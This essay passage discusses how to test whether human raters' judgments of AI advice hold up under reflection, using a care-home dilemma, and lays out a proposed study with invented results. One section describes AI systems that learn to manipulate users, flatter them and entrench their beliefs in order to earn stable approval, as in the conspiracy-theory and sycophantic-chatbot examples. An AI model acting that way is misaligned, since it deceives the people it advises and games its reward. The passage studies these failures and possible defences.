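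Sobel replies that idealization does bring existing facts into focus, but they are ordinary facts about what each option would be like. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. None of this requires the tester to know which flavour should win. Someone who wants an option only because they imagine it wrongly doesn't, in a sense, want *that* option, so Sobel thinks a desire based on an accurate picture has a better claim to count.

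A usable rule for the experimenter is therefore to allow whatever gives raters a more accurate picture of the options. For example, raters could spend a typical afternoon in a typical care home, but not watch a film of the home's worst night or undergo hypnosis.

The rule has limits, some of which Sobel acknowledges. He defends a theory of what is good for a person, and he accepts that such theories become much more contentious beyond matters of taste. Even a perfectly accurate picture of the mother's life in both places wouldn't tell the daughter how strongly her promise binds her. It also isn't clear that anyone can picture every option accurately. Sobel points out that someone who has already had a first kiss can't find out what a different one would have been like. Similarly, a daughter who has spent six hard months caring for her mother at home can't learn how the move would have felt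 without those months.

### The same arguments in a different order

If what people experience first changes how they judge what comes next, there may be no single verdict for idealization to reach. For example, two raters, Nadia and Tom, both lean slightly towards the move answer and have never thought much about promises. They read the same two texts, one of which describes the mother's dangerous nights. The other explains that she asked for the promise after watching her own mother decline in a care home, and said she would rather take risks in her own house than be safe in someone else's.

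Nadia reads about the nights first and concludes that safety takes priority once a person can no longer judge danger. When she then reads about the promise, she decides that it can't apply to dangers the mother can no longer judge, and she settles on "move". Tom reads about the promise first and concludes that a person's earlier wishes should govern her later life, including its risks. He then sees the nights as a practical problem to solve with the alarm and the night carer, and he settles on "stay".

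Both then pass every probe. Each repeats their original verdict three weeks later and applies their principles consistently to the son in the parallel case. Each can also answer the other's best argument by appealing to the principle they adopted first. Neither has misread anything or made an obvious error of reasoning.

Nadia and Tom may have differed from the start, so the experimenter would have to compare randomly chosen groups to find out whether reading order affects verdicts. Suppose 75% of those who read about the nights first end on "move", compared with 45% of those who read about the promise first, and almost nobody changes their verdict afterwards. Then, leaving chance aside, at least 30% of raters would have ended on a different answer if they had read the texts in the other order. The share could be as high as 80%, because raters who are affected in opposite ways cancel out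 in the totals.

An experimenter who had used only the first order might have reported that most people endorse "move" on reflection. The second order shows that this claim isn't justified. An idealized verdict may still exist, because two texts are a very small part of full reflection and the groups might still come to agree. The experimenter could test this by asking raters like Nadia and Tom to explain their principles to each other and then choose again. If the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, the order mattered only temporarily. If it survives several such exchanges, it becomes harder to believe that reflection leads to one answer. On the independent-fact view, one of the orders must have led many raters away from the truth, but their stability doesn't indicate which one.

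Even then, the test can rule out some answers. Suppose the raters also considered an answer that told the daughter to change nothing, and 97% rejected it in either order. The experimenter could then be fairly confident that this answer is bad advice, even though the choice between "move" and "stay" would remain open.

Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests trusting methods of reasoning where they agree, since agreement between very different methods is evidence that they lead to the truth. But the blogger also concedes in the post that reflection may only make beliefs consistent with each other, without correcting errors in their starting points.

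### Refusing the verdict that reflection recommends

Another objection to the endorsement view is that it makes people passive, because it seems to leave them nothing to do except find out what an idealized version of themselves would choose, and then do it. But if an experimenter told a rater who still prefers "stay" that nine in ten people who began with the same view and reasons ended up preferring "move", the rater might refuse to follow them and reply, "Perhaps I would too, but I don't want to become someone who thinks that way."

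Sobel argues that people don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town, for example, ask locals where to eat and don't regard the preferences they then form as foreign to them. If the rater refuses "move" because they lack some information, showing them what persuaded the others should help.

Sobel's reply is less convincing if the rater can explain the others' reasons accurately and still refuses. The rater may be deciding what kind of son or daughter to be, rather than wrongly predicting the result of their own reflection. On the independent-fact view, the refusal may still be a mistake, but the experimenter can't show that. The experimenter should therefore record the refusal separately and not correct it to "move". A refusal is also more informative than an acceptance, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people often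 accept verdicts that aren't theirs.

### When careful people still disagree

Suppose order makes no difference, and 60% of raters settle firmly on "move" and 40% on "stay". The test may have worked properly and shown that people have different values, though an experimenter who expected one correct answer might think it had failed.

Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter should check whether the two groups disagree about the facts. If those who prefer "move" think a night carer fails to turn up one night in ten, and those who prefer "stay" think it is one night in a hundred, better information may lead them to agree. If their estimates match, and each group can state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, they probably disagree about how much the promise should count. The two TASTE researchers who valued simplicity and novelty differently seem to have reached this point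 after one conversation.

If there is an independent fact about which advice is better, a stable split means that at least one group is wrong, however firmly it holds its judgment. On the endorsement view, "move" can be right for one person and "stay" for another. On either view, a developer who labels "move" as correct because 60% of raters chose it ignores the most useful result. It would be more accurate to train the AI system to explain that the advice depends on how much weight the daughter gives to the promise.

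The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, is less willing to treat disagreement as harmless. He notes that philosophers who have read the same arguments can reach very different conclusions, and that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also thinks most people lack the ability and philosophical training to reflect well on their values. If he is right, some stable disagreement comes from poor reflection that more probes of the same kind won't improve. An experimenter can look for this by checking whether raters who do better on known-answer items are less split. A narrower split would be only modest evidence, because people who reason well about checkable questions may still share a bias about promises.

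### Training an AI system to pass the test

So far, nobody has been trying to make the verdicts stable. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay about human-like philosophy, Dai objects that human evaluations "do not seem safe when subjected to superhuman optimization power". An AI system that searches a vast number of possible answers for those that people rate highly will find good answers, but also answers that exploit flaws in people's judgment. The better it searches, the more obscure the flaws it can find.

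His other objections make this one harder to answer. Human feedback on philosophical questions is slow and expensive, and has no trustworthy final standard. Scalable oversight methods have been underwhelming so far and face special difficulties in philosophy. A system may seem philosophically competent without having learned everything that matters. And people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, so developers have to choose between imposing one tradition on everyone and reproducing all of them, errors included.

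Developers who reward a system for stable approval can teach it to undermine users' reflection, which is what should make a merely flattering answer lose its appeal. Consider two versions of the answer about the move. The plain version gives the reasons for moving. The entrenching version adds that any doubts will only be guilt, that relatives who object are probably thinking of their inheritance, and that the daughter should tell everyone her decision today. The invented figures below show how many of 100 users would approve of each.

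| Version | Approve at first | Still approve after the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 60 |
| Entrenching | 75 | 70 |

Training on first reactions would favour the plain version, while training on stable approval would favour the entrenching one. This would happen even if the system did not intend to manipulate anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores higher.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. In an ordinary model of training, one fixed function assigns a reward to each thing the system does. In the paper's model, the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system can change. In one example, Bob at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him, but he becomes a believer, and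 it earns 100 points each time after that. If the system interacts with him more than twice, it earns the most by always showing them. Bob would also pass a stability test, because as a believer he would want the content even if he later stopped believing.

Judging the system by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but it would fail someone who starts with bad ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient, Charlie, initially approves of. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A stability test has the same problem. Rewarding the system according to the rater's last verdict encourages it to influence that verdict. Using the first verdict instead ignores the reflection the test was meant to capture.

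Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. Each definition either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. They also found that a different story about the same mathematical example could make the influence seem welcome. So a record of who changed their mind and when isn't enough to tell whether the system influenced them legitimately.

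A system can also entrench a belief without lying. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot picks examples to fit that belief, but the user treats them as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that such users' beliefs don't move towards the truth on average, although each user grows more confident.

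In the care-home case, suppose that 60 of 100 daughters tell the chatbot that their mothers would settle in a home, and 40 say they wouldn't. Each daughter starts out 60% sure that her mother would settle. Each also believes that eight in ten stories about similar patients would be happy if her mother would settle, and two in ten if she wouldn't. The chatbot gives each daughter ten stories to match what she said, with eight happy ones if she said her mother would settle and two if she said the opposite. In the first group, the odds that the mother would settle rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 6,000 to 1. In the second, they fall to about 1 to 2,700. Daughters in both groups are now more than 99.9% sure of their answers, and a single counterargument would hardly affect them, but none has learned anything about her mother.

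Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot showed them another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with a standard chatbot that had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. Confidence in that group still rose about as much as it did with deliberately sycophantic chatbots. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, but not enough to explain the fivefold difference. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary use, because three rounds of a number puzzle are very different from months of advice about a parent.

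People may also reward such systems voluntarily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity more than a non-sycophantic model's.

### Defences and their limits

Carlsmith argues that human concepts only have to withstand as much optimization as a particular system applies to them. A system that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour, for example, is less likely to look for strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. By the same reasoning, developers could remove most of the optimization pressure on stability tests by using them only to audit finished systems, never as a training reward. But a developer who audits 50 versions and releases the one with the most stable approval still selects for entrenchment, though more weakly than training would. Carlsmith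 considers manipulation an especially serious problem, because advanced AI systems may be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than advertisers can.

Another defence is to reward a system only for the near future, so that it gains nothing by changing what people will want later. Carroll and colleagues find that this can help but can also create other incentives to influence people.

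Experimenters can also limit the system's influence on the test by having other people write the counterarguments and having raters who have never used the system judge its answers. If approval is much more stable among regular users than among these raters, the system may be entrenching it. Regular users' approval may also be more stable because they have learned more, so experimenters should check whether they do better on related questions with known answers. This comparison won't detect an answer that entrenches approval in a single reading, as the entrenching version of the move answer might.

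Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that relies less on human approval. Developers would build several AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system on questions without them. A system couldn't score well by entrenching people's opinions, because the checkable answers don't depend on those opinions. But good reasoning about physics or forecasting may not carry over to ethics, where, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, reaching the right conclusion may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

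Dai doubts that such measures will be enough without a breakthrough in understanding how people *should* reflect on philosophical questions. He fears that AI systems will improve faster at convincing people than at philosophy. Stable approval would then become weaker evidence as the systems improved, even if the test stayed the same.

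## Running a complete test with human raters

An experimenter can combine the probes in one study lasting about three weeks. The study proposed here tests whether people's quick verdicts hold up across a family of dilemmas like the care-home case. Nobody has run it, and all the results given are invented.

### Items, raters and sessions

The experimenter writes ten dilemmas, each with two AI answers. One answer always puts a relative's safety first, and the other puts an earlier promise first. In one dilemma, a widower's eyesight is failing and his son once promised never to take away his car keys. Because all ten dilemmas involve the same conflict, the experimenter can add up the switches toward safety and the switches toward the promise. The experimenter also runs a pilot and removes any dilemma on which nearly everyone agrees, since even answers drawn at random from those raters would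 usually match.

Ten known-answer items cover related facts, such as how fast dementia usually progresses and who may legally decide for a patient. A few should be questions that most people get wrong. The experimenter also adds two pairs of identical answers to catch raters who call one answer in a pair much better than the other, which shows they are not reading. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also used identical pairs as a check.

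The raters are adults who have helped look after an older parent. On day 1 they choose the better answer in each pair, say whether it is slightly or much better, tick any answer they find acceptable, and give a one-sentence reason. Asking for reasons can change people's minds. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their view of whether a kidney patient's dependants should matter once they had to explain it. All raters therefore give reasons, and only after choosing.

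The experimenter waits until day 8 to randomly assign the raters to five arms, so that people who quit after the first session can't make the arms differ. Raters spend about three minutes on each item before choosing again.

| Arm | What raters do on day 8 |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Read 200 words on an unrelated subject |
| Guided deliberation | Write the best point for each answer, then explain how the case differs from a similar one they have judged |
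| Case against | Read 200 words against their first verdict |
| Case for | Read 200 words supporting their first verdict |
| Reversed wording | Read the unrelated text, then say which answer is *worse* advice |

Three writers each argue both sides of every item, using 200 words per argument. This is a weaker challenge than the social worker's 600 words, but reading twenty longer texts would exhaust the raters.

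On day 22, two weeks after the probe and three weeks after the first verdict, all raters answer the original question again with no added text. The page doesn't mark their earlier choice, because people often accept a choice as their own when it isn't.

Raters should avoid similar work between sessions. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after a long annotation job. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of the changes may have been noise, but others may have come from what they learned on the job.

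### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

The main comparison is between the case-against arm and the repetition arm. The experimenter calculates the excess revision and its 95% confidence interval. The verdicts pass if the whole interval is below 10 percentage points. They fail if the estimate is at least 10 points and the whole interval is above zero. Any other result is unresolved. Finding no significant difference isn't enough for a pass, because a small study can miss a large effect.

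The other three comparisons are secondary. If the experimenter treated all four as equally important and none of the probes had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 19%.

### How many raters the study needs

Suppose that 10% of verdicts change under repetition, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a rate of 20% in the case-against arm. The number of verdicts needed in each arm is

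n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rates are 10% and 20%. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many verdicts.

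The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, but some raters switch more readily than others, so ten verdicts from one person carry less information than ten from different people. If the correlation between one rater's switches is 0.1, the experimenter has to multiply the number of verdicts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That gives about 373 verdicts per arm, which takes 38 raters. The 0.1 is a guess, and at a correlation of 0.3 the study would need 73 raters per arm.

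Some raters will also drop out. If a quarter do, the experimenter has to recruit 51 per arm (38 / 0.75), or 255 in all. In the kidney experiment, only about a third of the participants who passed the attention checks completed three or more sessions. At that rate, this test would need 116 recruits per arm. If 255 raters each worked three hours at $14 an hour, which is what *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants, wages would come to at most about $10,700, plus the writers' fees.

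The assumption about noise matters far more than any of this. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same response again in only 68% of comparisons, which puts R0 near 32%. With R0 at 10%, a probe that changes one mind in eight raises the revision rate to 20%, but with R0 at 32% it raises the rate only to 36.5%, because noise hides more of the changes. Detecting that smaller increase would take about 331 raters per arm. A pilot with only the repetition arm is therefore worthwhile, so that researchers can improve the questions if the revision rate is much above 10%.

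### Reading the results

Suppose 40 raters finish in each arm, giving 400 verdicts on the dilemmas and 400 on the known-answer items. In every arm, 240 of the first verdicts on the dilemmas favoured safety and 160 favoured the promise. The last two columns show the known-answer items.

| Arm | Switched | Safety to promise | Promise to safety | Differed from first verdict on day 22 | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
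|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 40 (10%) | 20 | 20 | 10% | 95% | 85% |
| Guided deliberation | 56 (14%) | 30 | 26 | 13% | 95% | 75% |
| Case against | 100 (25%) | 76 | 24 | 22% | 90% | 50% |
| Case for | 32 (8%) | 16 | 16 | 9% | 97% | 92% |
| Reversed wording | 48 (12%) | 25 | 23 | 11% | 94% | 84% |

In the repetition arm, 10% of verdicts switched, in equal numbers each way, which gives an estimate of the noise. Random answers with the same 60–40 split would have switched 48% of the time, so most raters had some view. Suppose also that half of the 40 switched verdicts had switched back by day 22, as one would expect from noise.

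In the case-against arm, excess revision is 15 points, with an interval from about 8 to 22, so the verdicts fail. After the usual correction for noise, about 19% of verdicts really changed, nearly all of them away from safety. Raters abandoned 32% of their safety verdicts, compared with 8% in the repetition arm, but only 15% of their promise verdicts, compared with 12.5%. Support for safety fell from 60% to 47%. If 68 of the 100 switched verdicts were still switched two weeks later, many of these changes lasted.

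No raters changed their judgment after reading a supporting case, so merely reading an argument didn't make them switch. Reversing the question added 2 points (interval −4 to 8), which is a pass. Some loss of agreement is normal even with a faithful rewording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

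Guided deliberation added 4 points, but the interval reaches 10.2, just over the limit, so the result is unresolved. The experimenter should report it that way even though it would have passed under a slightly different rule.

On the known-answer items, 70% of first answers were right in every arm. In the case-against arm, 81% of the first answers that raters kept were right, compared with 32% of those they changed. In the repetition arm, the figures were 72% and 44%. The counterarguments therefore exposed factual errors much better than asking again did. These figures are much weaker evidence of how well the probe tests judgments about promises.

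The experimenter could then conclude that, among people who have cared for a parent, quick verdicts for safety in these ten dilemmas often change after the rater reads 200 words for the other side, while quick verdicts for the promise mostly hold up. This wouldn't show that keeping the promise is better advice, because the promise may just be easier to defend in 200 words, or raters may have deferred to anyone who disagreed with them. The design can't detect such deference because it doesn't also test raters with bare recommendations or bad arguments.

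We would also learn little from the study about the care-home case on its own. Each arm has only 40 verdicts on that case, so the margin of error on its excess revision would be about 16 points either way. A claim about that case alone needs the original plan with 800 raters.

### What to do with verdicts that fail

A developer who wants to train an AI system on these verdicts has several choices, and the best one depends on how the verdicts failed.

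| Pattern | Treatment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rater contradicts themselves about as often as chance, in every arm | Drop that rater's verdicts | Less data, from a narrower group of people |
| A rater wavers in both directions but does better than chance | Downweight the verdicts | More influence for people with simple or rigid views |
| Groups of raters settle firmly on different answers | Record the distribution | Many raters for each question |
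| Verdicts change with the wording, or the reasons show that raters read the question differently | Rewrite the question | Collecting every verdict again |
| Most switches go one way after an argument, and they last | Send the question to longer deliberation | Hours of each rater's time |

Dropping verdicts is simple but wasteful. Because slight preferences proved so unstable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built and tested its model on only the "much better" verdicts, which made up 291 of the 673 comparisons in which a participant had preferred one response. Discarding over half the data still left plenty of noise, because even strong preferences had failed to repeat about a quarter of the time.

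To downweight unreliable raters, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's influence on the reward model by a reliability score, such as the share of repeated items the rater answers consistently. With two-way choices, this score is too high for unreliable raters, because someone who answers by coin toss is consistent about half the time and would get a weight of 0.5. Doubling the share and subtracting one fixes this by giving the coin-tosser a weight of 0 and a rater who is 90% consistent a weight of 0.8. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether either filtering or weighting improves the reward model.

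One annotator's harm scores are a good example of verdicts that depend on wording. The annotator gave 100 out of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Averaging the two scores would give 50, or moderately harmful, which matches neither verdict. It would be better to rewrite the task to ask what could happen if someone followed the answer, and then collect new scores.

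The safety verdicts that failed in the invented study need longer deliberation, because they moved mainly in one direction and the change lasted. Forty raters could each spend two hours on one dilemma, reading both cases with replies and asking factual questions. At $14 an hour, that costs $1,120 per dilemma, whereas a four-minute verdict costs less than a dollar. Developers could afford it only for questions that many people ask or where bad advice does serious harm. If the raters still split 47 to 53, the developer should record the split. Until the raters have deliberated, it is safer to leave the failed verdicts out than to relabel them.

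### Projects in which raters reflect or look again

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested what they call *reflexive annotating*, in which raters examine how their own background shapes a judgment. Thirty online workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Afterward, they went back through each advertisement, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the relevant parts of their identity and explained why. Workers took 32 minutes on average and were paid about £4.80 for the two ratings. Five participants also gave hour-long interviews.

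Some participants had second thoughts. One called the job advertisement "very fair" but then noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Others recognized that they might be overlooking something, such as the needs of disabled people. The explanations also revealed problems that a rating alone would hide. For example, one participant objected that the beauty product excluded people on low incomes, but tagged the objection as gender.

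The reflection was hard on the raters. Participants described painful memories and guilt about their own advantages, and some wrote almost nothing, in one case only the word "Women". In the proposed study, raters who have nursed a dying parent should likewise be free to skip an item, and the experimenter should report how often they do.

Arzberger and colleagues wanted to explore how people reason, not to measure stability. Nobody rated the texts a second time, so the study has no revision rate, and it had no comparison group that rated without reflecting. Asking people about their ethnicity and gender just before a question about fairness may lead them to look for discrimination, which would be a demand effect. The researchers had also chosen texts with obvious cues of discrimination.

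In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model lead the reflection. In the main study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples among its neighbours' orchards and explained whether it behaved respectfully. The language model guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. Participants then labelled 50 new scenes. A reward model given the whole dialogue predicted these labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for one given only the participants' first explanations. The gain was similar in a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars.

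That result shows that reflective dialogue helps a model predict people's labels. But participants labelled the scenes only after the dialogue, so nobody knows which labels the dialogue changed. Several people revised their idea of respect because of the model's suggestions, so when the model predicted their labels, it may have been partly predicting the effect of its own suggestions.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to a delayed retest in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They built a browser extension that asks people to rate an AI conversation, then asks again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust rating changed in 40 cases, and in 32 of those it fell. One participant had shared a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before learning from a colleague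 that the employer had repealed the policy.

Real consequences test a judgment more strongly than any written argument. The daughter may judge the advice to move very differently after her mother has spent six weeks in the home. But that change would reflect how things turned out as well as how good the advice was at the time. The extension also had no repetition arm, so some of the 40 changes were probably noise. High ratings have more room to fall than to rise, which may explain part of the downward drift.

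Other projects show how results from a second round of judgments can mislead. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement between annotators rose on three tasks when they revised their own or each other's answers. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again, and their two sets of new scores matched each other more closely than either set matched the same annotator's first scores. The annotators may have converged on a better reading or on a shared habit. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees' agreement with reference labels rose from 65% to 92%, but only after they had seen those labels. According to the paper, the 92% figure measures responsiveness, not independent reliability. For the same reason, raters in the proposed study never see what other raters chose.

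Experimenters can also check whether raters look at the responses again. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked mouse movements and found that annotators reread a response in about half of all comparisons. Agreement between annotators was higher when they reread and lower when they read for a long time. A long reading time may therefore mean that the case is hard, and would be a poor reason to trust a verdict more.

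### What nobody has tried

None of these projects randomly assigned raters to judge the same pair of AI answers again either with or without a counterargument. None used the same probes on value questions and questions with known answers, or checked weeks later whether raters had kept the verdicts they changed in response to an argument. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, often in studies of lotteries, conspiracy theories or kidney patients.

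Developers can't fill the gap with data they already have. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically record the prompt, the two responses and the preferred one, but don't reliably identify the rater. Without knowing who the rater was, nobody can compare a person's first and second verdicts. Theory is also more developed than measurement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement mathematically, based on whether people still support a course of events by the standards they hold at the end of it, but leaves open how to find that out from them.

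The practical value of the test is also unknown. To measure it, a developer could train one reward model on every first verdict and another on an equal number of verdicts that survived the probes. New raters would then deliberate at length and judge which model gives higher scores to the better advice.
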